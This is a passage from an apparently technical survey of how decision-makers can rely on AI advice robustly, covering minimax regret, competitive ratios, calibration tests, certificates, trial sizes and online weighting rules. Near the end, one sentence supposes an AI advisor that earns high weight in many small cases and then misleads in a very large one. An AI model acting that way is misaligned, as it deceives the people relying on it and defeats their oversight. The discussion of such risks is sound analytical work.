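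A lottery also raises a question of fairness, because two patients with the same symptoms may receive different treatment for no medical reason. One reply is that both had the same chance of each treatment and nobody knew which was better. Medicine accepts random assignment in clinical trials on similar grounds. If someone records the outcomes, a lottery also produces a fair comparison between the doctor and the AI, which could soon make the lottery unnecessary. But people normally consent to a trial, and a trial has an end date. A hospital that ran a permanent lottery without telling patients, or without checking the results, could not defend it by comparing it to a trial.

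Refusing to randomise also has a drawback, and it doesn't always lead to more caution. If the decision-maker in the example must treat all unsure cases alike, the minimax-regret choice is to defer to the AI in every one, because her largest regret is then 5 points, compared with 15 if she ignores it. She could then fall 5 points below her baseline, instead of 3.75 with randomising. She would ignore the AI only if its possible accuracy extended further below 55% than above it.

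Sometimes she can hedge without a lottery. If her confidence had more than two levels, she could defer in the cases where she was least sure, which would give her a reason to treat patients differently. If her task is to give a probability instead of choosing an action, she can report a number between the extremes and treat all patients the same way.

### Learning from signals that may be worthless

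*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who has to form such a probability from signals of unknown quality. Che and colleagues choose regret because a maxmin learner would ignore all the data, whereas under regret, ignoring data that might have been informative counts against her. They point out that other studies using maxmin avoided this problem only by assuming that every signal is informative to some minimum degree.

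In their main model, the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the learner sees n yes-or-no signals. The signals are independent given the true answer and all have the same accuracy, which may be anywhere from 50% to 100%. She reports a probability of yes. Her regret is the squared difference between her report and that of someone who knows the accuracy, averaged over the signals she might see. As with the maxmin rules chosen in advance, she fixes her whole rule before seeing any signals.

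Che and colleagues solve this as a game against an imaginary opponent, nature, that chooses the accuracy to maximise her regret. When there is a single signal, nature makes it worthless or perfect with equal probability, and she reports 75% after a yes. The best report is 50% if the signal is worthless and 100% if it is perfect, so hers is off by 25 points either way and her regret is 0.0625. She doesn't need to randomise, because under squared error she can hedge by reporting a number in the middle.

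When there are two signals, nature makes both worthless with a probability of about 59% and both perfect otherwise. By the paper's formula, she should report about 79% after two yeses and 50% after one yes and one no. Her largest possible regret falls to about 0.043.

With many signals, she would easily recognise perfect ones, since they would all agree. Nature therefore mixes worthless signals, with a probability of about 52%, with weakly informative ones whose accuracy is roughly

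0.5 + 0.8 / √n.

That is 58% for 100 signals and 50.8% for 10,000. In both cases, the expected number of correct signals is about 1.6 standard deviations above half, so the larger sample contains no more evidence in total than the smaller one. Someone who knew the signals were informative could learn a good deal from a majority of that size, but the learner can't tell whether it reflects information or luck. Her worst-case regret therefore never falls to zero, however many signals she collects. Che and colleagues prove that the worst-case signals weaken at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n, with more than two kinds of signal and under every scoring rule that strictly rewards honest probabilities.

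A real source of advice doesn't get worse because someone consults it more often. If its accuracy is fixed at any level above 50%, the learner eventually finds the right answer, but more slowly than someone who knows the accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 signals are yes. Someone who knew each signal was 60% accurate would be more than 99.9% sure of yes, while the robust rule gives yes a probability of about 88%.

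Che and colleagues call this delay the asymptotic price of robustness. The squared error of the person who knows the accuracy shrinks exponentially with n, while the robust learner's shrinks exponentially with √n. When errors are this small, reaching a squared error of 0.0001 takes the informed person about twice as many signals as reaching 0.01, and takes the robust learner about four times as many. With only a few signals, the robust learner may instead read too much into them. Her report of 75% after a single yes is too high if the signal's accuracy is 60%.

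These results require signals that are independent and at least 50% accurate, so they don't cover repeated answers from similar AI models, whose errors overlap, or an advisor that misleads on purpose.

### Algorithms with predictions

Computer scientists have developed another way to accept a limited loss when decisions have to be made step by step before the future is known. They judge a rule by its competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of its cost to the cost of the best plan in hindsight. Like regret, the competitive ratio compares a rule with what a better-informed person could have done and doesn't require a prior, but it is a quotient rather than a difference.

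*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) introduced a general framework for adding forecasts to such rules. Its main problem concerns a computer that can hold only k items in its fast memory. When the computer needs an item that isn't there, it must fetch it and drop another. In hindsight, the best choice is always to drop the item whose next use is furthest away, so an obvious way to use a forecaster is to drop the item it predicts will be needed last.

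Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show how badly this can go. In one example, the memory holds two items. The computer needs item A once, then items B and C alternately for the next ten requests, and then the cycle repeats. Each time A appears, the forecaster wrongly predicts that it will return in two steps. Although just two of every 11 forecasts are wrong, an algorithm that trusts them never drops A, so it has to fetch B or C at all ten requests. The best plan needs only two fetches per cycle.

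Their own algorithm adapts an established method that never drops a recently used item while older ones remain. It uses the forecasts to choose among the older items, and switches to choosing at random if the forecasts keep causing extra fetches. With perfect forecasts, it makes at most twice as many fetches as the best plan. With the worst forecasts, its bound is twice the one Lykouris and Vassilvitskii derive for the established method without forecasts.

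### Renting or buying skis

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) applies the framework to a simpler problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b. Without a forecast, the fixed plan with the best guarantee is to rent until day b and then buy, which ensures that she never pays more than twice what she would have paid with hindsight.

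With a forecast, she chooses a trust parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. If the forecast is for at least b days, she buys on day λb. If it is for fewer, she waits until day b/λ. Fractions round up to the next whole day. With a price of 10 and λ = 0.5, these are days 5 and 20, and her total costs are as follows:

| Length of season | Best plan in hindsight | No forecast: buy on day 10 | Long forecast: buy on day 5 | Short forecast: buy on day 20 |
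|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 days | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 days | 10 | 19 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 days | 10 | 19 | 14 | 29 |

If a forecast of a long season is right, she pays 14 instead of 19, but if the season ends on day 5, she pays 14 instead of 5.

Kumar and colleagues define a rule's consistency as its bound when the forecast is exactly right, and its robustness as its bound for any forecast. (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii had earlier used "robust" for a rule whose performance declines gradually as forecasts get worse.) The skier's rule has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ, which are 1.5 and 3 in this example. Without the forecast, both would be 2.

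Both bounds follow from the day she buys. After a long forecast, she pays at most λb in rent and b for the skis. If the season is long, the best plan costs b, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If the season ends on the day she buys, renting throughout would have cost λb, so the ratio is at most (b + λb)/(λb) = 1 + 1/λ. Waiting until day b/λ after a short forecast gives the same robustness. At a price of 10, the actual ratios are slightly below the bounds, at 1.4 for a correct forecast and 2.9 in the worst case.

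Kumar and colleagues also bound the damage from errors of intermediate size. If the forecast is wrong by η (eta) days and the best plan costs OPT, the ratio is at most

1 + λ + η / [(1 − λ) OPT],

and never more than 1 + 1/λ.

The long wait after a short forecast saves her money if the forecast is slightly too low. With a forecast of nine days, for example, she pays 12 in a 12-day season if she plans to buy on day 20, whereas buying on day 10 would have cost her 19. If the forecast is right, the two plans cost the same because the season ends before day 10. But if the season lasts 20 days or more, she pays 29 instead of 19.

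The rule doesn't guarantee a gain over buying on day 10, and neither does any other fixed plan. If she buys earlier, the season may end that day, and if she buys later, it may go on.

Measuring loss as a ratio instead of a difference also affects the result. Compared with buying on day 10, buying on day 5 can cost her at most 9 more, and it saves her 5 if the season is long. Buying on day 1 can also cost her at most 9 more, but it saves her 9 if the season is long. Day 5 looks better than day 1 only as a ratio, because at worst she pays 14 instead of 5, rather than 10 instead of 1. Competitive ratios therefore suit someone who minds overpaying by 9 for one day of skiing more than she minds overpaying by 9 over a longer season.

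A skier who knows something about the forecaster's record can use it to choose λ, rather than choosing by temperament. Kumar and colleagues suggest future research on using the distribution of forecast errors, and a simple case shows why this would help. Suppose every wrong forecast of a long season is followed by a season of exactly five days, the least favourable length for someone who buys on day 5. Buying on day 5 still saves money on average, compared with waiting until day 10, if more than 9/14 (about 64%) of long forecasts are right.

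In their simulations, the purchase price was 100 and the season was equally likely to be any length from 1 to 400 days. The rule with λ = 0.5 had a lower average ratio than the best randomised method without forecasts until the standard deviation of the forecast error reached about 200 days. With seasons that varied so widely, even a poor forecast was useful. The simulated errors were also centred on zero, so the simulations don't show how the rule performs when forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

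### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that a cleverer rule cannot give the skier the benefit of a good forecast without the extra risk. When the purchase price is large, any fixed plan with a consistency of 1 + λ has a robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ, a result that two earlier papers had also reached.

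For example, at a price of 10, she must spend at most 15 to stay within 1.5 times the best cost after a correct long forecast, so she has to buy by day 6. If the season then ends on day 6, she has paid 15 instead of 6, a ratio of 2.5. Buying earlier makes the ratio worse. At this low price the limit is therefore 2.5 rather than 3, so the rule of Kumar and colleagues leaves a little room for improvement. She could reach 2.5 by buying on day 6 after a long forecast and on day 10 after a short one, but she would lose the protection against forecasts that are slightly too low.

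She can get better terms by choosing the purchase day at random. Without a forecast, this lowers the best possible bound from 2 to about 1.58. With one, Kumar and colleagues give a randomised rule that, for large prices, has a robustness of 3 and a consistency of about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for the fixed plan. Wei and Zhang prove that no rule with a robustness of γ (gamma) can have a consistency below

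γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)),

which is 1.22 when γ is 3, so the randomised rule can't be improved either.

If γ is 2, the limit is 1.39. A skier who now follows the fixed plan without a forecast could therefore switch to a randomised rule with a forecast, keep her worst-case bound of 2, and have a bound of 1.39 when the forecast is right. These bounds apply to her average cost over the random choice, so she may still pay more in a particular season than she would have under her old plan. Her worst-case bound is also higher than the 1.58 guaranteed by the best randomised rule without a forecast.

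How much robustness she must give up depends on the problem. In a second problem that both papers study, a machine must complete several jobs of unknown length while minimising the sum of their finishing times. With hindsight, the best plan is to run the shortest jobs first. Without forecasts, giving every unfinished job an equal share of the machine's time keeps the sum to at most twice that of the best plan.

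Kumar and colleagues divide the machine's time between the two approaches, much as Manski divides a population between two treatments. Half the time goes to the job that the forecasts rank as shortest, and the other half is shared equally among all the jobs. The total completion time is then at most 1.5 times the best possible if the forecasts are right, and at most 4 times the best possible however wrong they are.

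Wei and Zhang find the exact trade-off for two jobs. Equal sharing has a bound of 1.33. A rule that matches the best plan whenever the forecasts are right cannot have a bound below 2 when they are wrong. If the rule may do up to 10% worse than the best plan when the forecasts are right, the worst-case bound falls to about 1.63. With n jobs, any rule that is optimal under correct forecasts can be n times as bad as the best plan under wrong ones, which is as bad as running the jobs in an arbitrary order.

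## Using calibration, certificates and trial data in place of assumptions

Robust rules need limits on how good or bad the advice might be. So far the decision-maker has mostly had to assume these limits, but she can sometimes use evidence instead. A developer can test whether an AI's probabilities match how often events happen, and an analyst can attach a bound to a recommendation. The decision-maker can also run a trial herself or track how well the advice performs as she uses it. These kinds of evidence support different guarantees, and a guarantee that covers one user may not cover another.

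### Acting on calibrated forecasts

If an AI's forecasts are calibrated, meaning they match how often events happen, a user who relies only on the forecasts can do no better than treat each one as the true probability. The earlier bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the answer is yes. When the AI forecasts 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time, so accepting earns 0.3 on average. When it forecasts 20%, accepting loses 0.2 on average. The user can't tell apart cases with the same forecast, so the best rule is to accept whenever the forecast is above 40%. The same argument works for any payoffs, however the cases arise.

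Calibration protects a person who knows nothing about individual cases. Without the AI, she would take the same action every time. Trusting calibrated forecasts works at least as well as any other rule based on them, including ignoring them and taking that same action. She does better if some forecast changes her best action. An AI that always forecasts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't improve her decisions.

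Someone with information of her own doesn't have this protection, because her baseline is not a rule that uses only the forecast. A calibrated AI that always forecasts either 75% or 25% is right 75% of the time overall, but it may be right much less often in the cases where she is unsure and would rely on it. She needs the forecasts to be calibrated within those cases, which a developer can't check without knowing when she is unsure.

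Full calibration is also hard when there are many possible outcomes. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the amount of data needed to calibrate a forecaster without reducing its accuracy grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They also cite evidence that neural networks and language models are systematically miscalibrated in practice.

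### When forecasts are only partly calibrated

Kiyani's team asks what a maxmin decision-maker should do if the forecasts have passed some tests of calibration but not all. A test gives each forecast v a weight h(v), and the AI passes if its weighted errors average zero:

E[h(f) × (Y − f)] = 0,

where f is the forecast and Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The uncertainty set contains every function q(v) that could be the true frequency of yes after a forecast of v, given the tests that the AI has passed.

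Suppose the AI forecasts 20%, 50% and 80% equally often, and the bet again costs 0.4.

| What she knows about the forecasts | Maxmin rule | Lowest expected profit per case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always refuse | 0 |
| They are right on average over all cases | Always accept | 0.10 |
| They are right on average above 40%, and right on average below 40% | Accept above 40% | 0.167 |
| They are fully calibrated | Accept above 40% | 0.167 |

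In the second row, she knows that half of all answers are yes, so she earns 0.1 by always accepting. If she trusted the forecasts instead, she could lose 0.1. This would happen if the answer was yes in every case with a forecast of 20%, which she would reject, because it would then be yes in only 25% of the cases she accepted.

In the third row, she knows that the answer is yes in 65% of the cases with a forecast of 50% or 80%. Accepting them all earns 2/3 × (0.65 − 0.4) = 0.167, even if the individual forecasts are wrong. For instance, the true frequencies might be 35% after a forecast of 50% and 95% after a forecast of 80%. She would then do better to refuse at 50%. But if the two frequencies were swapped, accepting only at 80% would lose money.

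Kiyani and colleagues find the maxmin rule for any finite list of tests by a duality argument:

1. Imagine an opponent who chooses the true frequencies q(v) to hurt her. By a minimax theorem, the most she can guarantee equals the least that the opponent could leave to someone who knew q. Let val(p) be the best payoff available when the probability of yes is p, which in the example is the larger of 0 and p − 0.4. The opponent then minimises the average of val(q(v)), subject to the tests.
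2. Attach a price λ to each test, so that the opponent pays for departing from it instead of facing a strict constraint. The problem then splits into a separate one for each forecast v, which is to choose the p that minimises val(p) + p × Σ λh(v), with the sum taken over the tests.
3. Choose the prices that leave the opponent with the highest minimum. At those prices, some solution q*(v) passes all the tests, and she should act as if q*(v) were the true probability.

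The second row of the table uses one test, which gives every forecast a weight of 1 and has a multiplier of −1. The opponent minimises val(p) − p, which is −0.4 when p is at least 0.4 and higher when p is below 0.4. Adding back the average forecast of 0.5 gives 0.1, the figure in the table.

Under the maxmin rule, the decision maker therefore always acts on some probability, though not necessarily the forecast. If the tests cover ranges of forecasts, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, she should replace each forecast with the average forecast in its range. Many practitioners already recalibrate their models this way, so they could use the rule without further work.

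The forecast itself is the right probability to act on if the AI passes one test for each action. For every action, the errors must average zero over the cases in which someone who trusted the forecasts would take that action. This property is called decision calibration, and the third row of the table is an example. The proof has three steps:

1. The forecasts might all be true, so no rule's worst case can be better than its payoff if they are.
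2. If the forecasts are all true, no rule that uses only the forecast earns more than trusting them.
3. Under decision calibration, trusting them earns that same payoff for every q in the set, because the payoff from an action depends only on the average outcome in the cases where she takes it.

Trusting the forecasts therefore gives the best worst-case result. Passing further tests doesn't change this, which is why the last two rows of the table match. For a doctor choosing among three treatments, the forecasts need to pass only three tests, even if there are hundreds of possible diagnoses.

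However, the tests depend on the user's payoffs. Someone who pays 0.6 for the same bet would accept only after a forecast of 80%. The tests in the third row allow that forecast to come true just 35% of the time, and she would then lose 0.25 per bet on average. A developer can protect several kinds of user by adding the tests for each of them.

Real forecasts will pass such tests only approximately. If each test may be off by ε, Kiyani's team proves that the worst case from trusting the forecasts is within mLε of the best possible worst case, where m is the number of actions and L measures how strongly payoffs depend on the outcome. For the bet, m is 2 and L is 1, so an error of 0.01 in each test puts the worst case at most 0.02 per case below the best possible.

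The researchers also tried a weaker test that some models pass almost automatically. A neural network with a linear final layer, trained to minimise squared error, makes errors that are uncorrelated with its forecasts, in the sense that E[f × (Y − f)] is zero. They trained such networks to predict daily bicycle rentals and Californian house prices, and used the forecasts to choose among three levels of staffing or investment. On ordinary data, the maxmin rule based on this test scored about 2% lower than trusting the forecasts for bicycles and 4% lower for houses. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt a trusting user as much as the test allowed, the maxmin rule scored 5% higher for bicycles and 7% higher for houses. Nobody knows how often real changes are that unfavourable, so the expected benefit of this protection is unknown.

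All these results compare rules that use only the forecast. When the decision-maker also knows something about each case, the same reasoning works if the AI passes the tests on just the cases she is unsure about.

### Recommendations that come with a bound

Some decision-makers receive a recommendation from an analyst instead of a forecast. *Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) studies recommendations that come with a certificate, which is a number R, calculated from data, such that the loss from the recommended action is at most R with probability at least 1 − α. The probability is over the samples the analyst might have drawn, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution the analyst treats as possible.

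An analyst can produce a certificate from a confidence set, a range of values that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. She picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set and reports that loss as R. If the set contains the true value, the loss can't exceed R.

Andrews and Chen prove that analysts can make certified decisions without any method other than choosing the minimax action over a confidence set estimated from data. For any certified recommendation, the parameter values for which its certificate would be correct form a confidence set, because the certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The minimax action over that set has a bound at least as low as the original one.

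Suppose the person receiving the recommendation also has a default action with a known expected loss C, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. If she adopts the recommendation only when R is at most C, her expected loss is at most

C + α(1 − C).

If a certificate is correct, the decision-maker's expected loss is no more than C, her expected loss under the default. If it is incorrect, which has a probability of at most α, her loss can exceed C by at most 1 − C. Her expected loss can therefore rise by at most α(1 − C). In the two-confidence example, she is wrong 27.5% of the time without the AI, so with 95% certificates her error rate can rise by at most 0.05 × 72.5, or about 3.6 percentage points. If the recommendation is to defer only when she is unsure, her error rate can rise by no more than 27.5 points even if the AI is always wrong in those cases, so the limit falls to 0.05 × 27.5, or about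 1.4 points.

These limits are averages over the samples the analyst might have drawn. An organisation that runs one trial and applies the result to all later cases has up to a 5% chance of adopting a harmful rule, and the harm continues until someone notices.

A certificate therefore doesn't provide a guaranteed gain, and someone who cares only about the worst case may never act on one. Andrews and Chen consider a less extreme person who gives a weight ω to the worst case and the remaining weight to her own prior. Certificates are usually cautious, so she may expect the recommendation to beat the default even when R is somewhat above C. Let r be the highest certificate at which her prior alone would favour adoption. If ω is high enough, she never adopts. Otherwise, she adopts whenever R is at most C, refuses whenever R is at least r, and in between adopts with probability

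min{1, t(1 − C)/(R − C)},

where t falls as ω rises. With C = 0.3, r = 0.5 and t = 0.1, she always adopts if R is 0.37 or less, adopts 70% of the time if it is 0.40, and 47% of the time if it is 0.45. The result assumes that she bases her choice on the certificate alone and expects lower losses when certificates are lower.

She only has to believe that the certificates are valid, not that the analyst is skilled or shares her goals. Andrews and Chen suggest that an analyst could back up a claim of validity by selling insurance, at a price of α, that pays 1 if the certificate turns out to be wrong. If the certificates are valid, the analyst doesn't lose money on average. A valid certificate isn't necessarily useful, since one that always gives R = 1 is also valid.

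A certificate also covers only the question the analyst asked. One of the paper's applications is a Seattle programme that helps low-income families move to neighbourhoods where children do better as adults. If families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, the certified average improvement in adult income rank is at least 4.0 percentiles, with 95% confidence. But if they could cluster in the worst 35% of those neighbourhoods, about as concentrated as families were in the real programme, the certified improvement is slightly below zero. Similarly, a certificate for an AI's accuracy on the average scan doesn't cover the scans that doctors choose to send it.

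In another application, Andrews and Chen chose between AI models using scores from the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had a higher estimated score than Mimo 2.5 after allowing for price, but the estimate was less precise. Methods that maximize the guaranteed score chose Mimo 2.5. Someone who wants a guarantee may therefore prefer an AI with a lower but more precisely estimated score.

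### How many cases a trial needs

The decision-maker in the two-confidence example can run her own trial. She is right in 55% of her unsure cases, so she needs to be confident that the AI is right in at least 55% of them. Suppose she checks n such cases and finds the AI right in 65% of them.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. If the cases are independent, the chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). This equals 5% when

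n = ln(20) / (2t²).

She can tolerate overestimating the AI's accuracy by 10 points, so t is 0.10 and n is 3.0 / 0.02, or about 150. The 95% lower bound on the AI's accuracy is then 55%.

| Observed accuracy in unsure cases | Cases needed for a 95% lower bound of 55% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 600 |
| 65% | 150 |
| 70% | 67 |
| 80% | 24 |

Halving the margin over her own accuracy quadruples the number of cases she needs. Since she is unsure only half the time, she has to go through about 300 cases to find 150 where she is unsure.

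Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation shows that 52 right answers out of 80 would be enough. But she doesn't know in advance how well the AI will do. If its true accuracy is 65%, it will score 65% or more in only about half of all 150-case trials. To have a 90% chance of passing by Hoeffding's standard, she should plan for about 340 cases.

She doesn't have to act on the AI's answers during the trial if the right answers become known anyway. She can record her own answer and how sure she is, then look at the AI's answer, and check both later. The cases must be a random sample of those she will face and be unsure about. A trial on cases of every kind could lead her to choose the wrong system, because a less accurate model that makes up for an expert's weaknesses may be the better advisor, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out.

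### When data improve a robust decision

A trial narrows the uncertainty set, but a maxmin decision based on the narrower set isn't always better than one made without data. Cheng finds that whether it is better depends on the method used to narrow the set and on the kind of decision.

Maximum likelihood, one of the most common methods in statistics, keeps only the explanations under which the observed data were most probable, and this can be a bad way to narrow the possibilities. In one of Cheng's examples, Netflix is deciding how to promote a film. Either every viewer has a 1/3 chance of liking it, or each viewer's chance is 3/5 or 1, in any pattern across viewers. Heavy promotion earns 2 if a viewer likes the film and loses 1 otherwise. Light promotion earns 0.5 if the viewer likes it and nothing otherwise. Without data, the maxmin choice is light promotion, which earns at least 1/6 per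 viewer on average.

Suppose every viewer's true probability of liking the film is 1/3, and a third of a large sample like it. For every three viewers, the true explanation gives the data a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. But Netflix could also suppose that the viewers who liked the film were certain to like it, and that the others had a 3/5 probability of liking it. This gives a higher probability, 1 × 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16, so maximum likelihood rules out the true explanation. A larger sample makes this mistake more certain. Netflix then switches to heavy promotion and earns nothing on average, instead of 1/6.

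The false explanation fits the data better because it has a separate probability for each viewer, and we can choose those probabilities to match what happened. Someone studying an AI's log would make a similar mistake by assuming that the AI was certain to be right on exactly the questions it happened to get right.

Cheng proves that whenever the narrower set excludes the truth, the data worsen at least one choice between a certain payoff and an uncertain one. Cheng proposes instead to keep an explanation if its average probability over the sample is close to the observed frequency. In the example, this rule keeps the probability of 1/3 and discards the others, which each average at least 3/5. With enough data, the law of large numbers ensures that the true explanation stays in the set.

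In what Cheng calls monotone decision problems, using data to narrow the range of possible values does no harm as long as the range still contains the true value. In these problems, each option's payoff is a constant plus the same uncertain quantity multiplied by a positive number or zero. The two-confidence example is one of them, because if she defers in a share s of her unsure cases, her accuracy is 0.725 + 0.5s(q − 0.55), so a higher q never makes any option worse. Suppose she ignores the AI because q could be as low as 0.45, and a trial then raises the lower limit to 0.60. She starts deferring, and if the true q is still in the range, she gains at least 2.5 points. With a 95% confidence set, there is therefore at most a 5% chance that the data lead her to a worse choice.

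The assurance fails if the options do well in opposite circumstances. Suppose Netflix can either keep the film in its recommendations or remove it. Keeping it earns 1 from each viewer who likes it and loses 1 from each who doesn't. Removing it earns 1 for each viewer who would have disliked it and nothing for the rest. Without data, the maxmin choice is to remove it. If the data correctly rule out a 1/3 probability that a viewer likes the film, the worst case for keeping it rises to 0.2 while the worst case for removing it stays at 0, so Netflix keeps it. But if the probability is in fact 3/5 for every viewer, keeping the film earns 0.2, and removing it would have earned 0.4.

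A decision-maker whose own accuracy is uncertain can have the same problem, and measuring each option against the baseline avoids it here too. When the probability is 3/5, keeping the film instead of removing it lowers the payoff by 0.2, so by this measure Netflix would not change its decision.

Standard confidence intervals for trial data assume that the AI has the same chance of being right in every case. Cheng also proves that, in large samples, these intervals are still valid for the average chance when the chances differ, because differing chances make the total number of right answers less variable. For example, if the AI is certain to be right in half the cases and has a 30% chance in the rest, the variance of the total is less than half what it would be with a 65% chance in every case.

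Predicting new cases is harder. If the AI is right in 65 of 100 unsure cases, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for its accuracy runs from 55% to 74%. But if a tenth of the AI's chance of being right in each case depends on features she can't observe, the range for the next case in Cheng's model is 45% to 84%. The trial would then no longer justify deferring to the AI, because future cases could all be less favourable than those she tested.

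### Keeping score over repeated decisions

Someone who makes the same kind of decision many times can start using the AI without a trial and adjust as results come in. In the theory of online learning, the strategies that a learner chooses between are called experts, and "ignore the AI" can be one of them. The learner doesn't have to assume anything about how the cases arise, and the AI can change from one case to the next.

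Standard methods in this field limit the learner's shortfall against the best expert in hindsight to an amount roughly proportional to √T over T cases. But she can fall short of every expert by that much, including her baseline. *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* (Even-Dar, Kearns, Mansour and Wortman, 2008) showed that she can instead limit her shortfall against one chosen expert to a constant, however many cases there are, but her possible shortfall against the best expert then grows slightly faster than √T.

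Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting Easy Data in Online Optimization*, built on one of their methods. For the two-confidence decision-maker, a version works as follows:

1. She starts with a weight of 0.1 on the AI and 0.9 on her own answer.
2. In each unsure case, she defers with a probability equal to the AI's share of the total weight, which is 10% at first.
3. When she learns the right answer, she does nothing if she and the AI had agreed. If they had disagreed, she raises the AI's weight by 10% if it was right and lowers it by 10% if it was wrong. The weight on her own answer never changes.

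If the AI is wrong in every disagreement, its weight falls from 0.1 to 0.09, then to 0.081, and so on. The sum of these weights never exceeds 1, so she loses at most about one right answer in total.

A short proof covers every other pattern. Let W be the total weight, which starts at 1. After each case, W is multiplied by 1 plus 0.1 times her expected gain over the baseline in that case. Since ln(1 + z) is never more than z, her total expected gain is at least ln(W) / 0.1. W can't fall below 0.9, the weight on her own answer, so her expected loss is at most about 1.05 right answers. If the AI does well, its weight makes W large, which guarantees her a large expected gain.

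The table applies this bound to 1,000 unsure cases, with right and wrong answers in the proportions that independent errors would produce. The figures hold for the cases in any order.

| AI's accuracy in unsure cases | Change in right answers if she always defers | Lowest expected change under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −350 | −1 |
| 60% | +50 | +8 |
| 70% | +150 | +103 |
| 80% | +250 | +204 |

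She gets most of the benefit of a good AI and risks losing about one right answer, without knowing anything about the AI's accuracy in advance. The weights let her choice depend on results, which a fixed maxmin rule can't do. With a step smaller than 10%, she learns more slowly but can capture a larger share of the gain over a long run.

The figures are averages over her random choices of when to defer, so luck can make the result better or worse. They hold only if the AI cannot predict each random choice. The limit of about one right answer assumes that every case matters equally. If the stakes vary, the limit is roughly one case with the highest possible stakes. An AI could gain a high weight in many small cases and then mislead her in a very large one, and the rule would give her little protection.

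The rule also requires her to learn what would have happened under both options, including when she kept her own answer. This is easy for yes-or-no forecasts, since the outcome shows which answer was right. But a doctor who follows the AI and prescribes one drug never sees how the patient would have done on another.

Researchers call this more limited feedback a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The doctor can learn about the AI's choices only by following them, and each attempt puts a patient at risk. If she is right 55% of the time and the AI might always be wrong, limiting her total expected loss to one right answer allows fewer than two attempts, which would teach her almost nothing.

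*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) therefore allows the learner to lose up to a share α of what the baseline would have earned. Her total payoff must stay within this limit at every point in time, with high probability. If α is 5%, she can let the AI decide one case in 20 at first, even if it fails in all of them. As the evidence for the AI improves, the method counts the payoff that the AI has almost certainly earned towards the required total, which lets her use it more often. At one case in 20, collecting the 150 results in the trial example would take 3,000 cases she is unsure about, though early successes would reduce that number.

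## What the rules cost when the uncertainty is misjudged

A trial can narrow the uncertainty set, but the decision-maker still has to decide how large to leave it. If she leaves out the true joint distribution, she is not guaranteed to do as well as her baseline. If she keeps distributions she could safely have ruled out, the guarantee holds but she may waste useful advice. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that small sets can lead to catastrophic decisions and large sets to overly pessimistic ones. Simple arithmetic gives the size of both losses in two of the earlier examples.

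### Misjudging how good the AI's forecasts are

In the forecasting example, the covariance s between the AI's forecast and the truth was between 0.3 and 0.6, and the decision-maker added 0.109 times the residual AI signal to her own forecast. With a coefficient of b, her mean squared error changes by

0.92b² − 2b(s − 0.2),

where 0.92 is the variance of the residual and 0.2 is the known covariance between the two forecasts. With b at 0.109, this is 0.011 − 0.217(s − 0.2).

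| True s | Change in her error | Largest possible reduction if she knew s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.076 | 0.174 |
| 0.3 | −0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | +0.011 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.033 | 0.011 |

If s is 0.6, she misses 0.098 of a possible 0.174 reduction in error because of her caution. If s is 0.1, below the minimum she assumed, her error rises by 0.033 from a baseline of 0.5.

The rule breaks even at 0.25, so she can be somewhat wrong about the minimum without losing anything. Let m be the margin she assumes, which is the assumed minimum of s minus 0.2, and let t be the true margin, s − 0.2. The robust coefficient is m / 0.92, and substituting it into the formula gives a reduction in error of

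m(2t − m) / 0.92.

This is positive when t is more than half of m. She assumed a margin of 0.1, so she gains if the true margin is above 0.05. The same holds for any variance of the residual, because the variance only scales the result.

Someone who knew the true margin t would reduce her error by t² / 0.92. A decision-maker who assumes a minimum margin of m gets a share of that reduction equal to 1 − (1 − m/t)². If she assumes half the true margin, she still gets 75% of the possible gain. If she assumes twice the true margin, she gets nothing, and if she assumes three times, she loses three times as much as she could have gained. Since she can lose much more by overestimating a useful AI than the gain she might miss by underestimating it, she has good reason to set the minimum below her best guess. If she sets it at half her best guess, she misses a quarter of the gain if the guess is right,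 and she avoids a loss unless the guess is more than four times too high.

### Misjudging the alignment probability

Dworczak and Smolin showed that a decision maker choosing between two actions with no private information should follow every recommendation or none, depending on the gains G and losses L at stake. Suppose G is 3 and L is 2, the same proportions as in the health agency's problem when half the patients have Covid and the AI knows which ones. She should then follow the AI if the alignment probability α is above 0.6.

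Her baseline is 1 and following the AI guarantees 5α − 2, so the difference is 5α − 3 in the worst case.

| She believes | The truth is | What she does | Result against the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | Follows the AI | Can lose 0.5 against the baseline |
| α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | Ignores the AI | Forgoes a guaranteed gain of 1 |
| α = 0.95 | α = 0.65 | Follows the AI | No loss |

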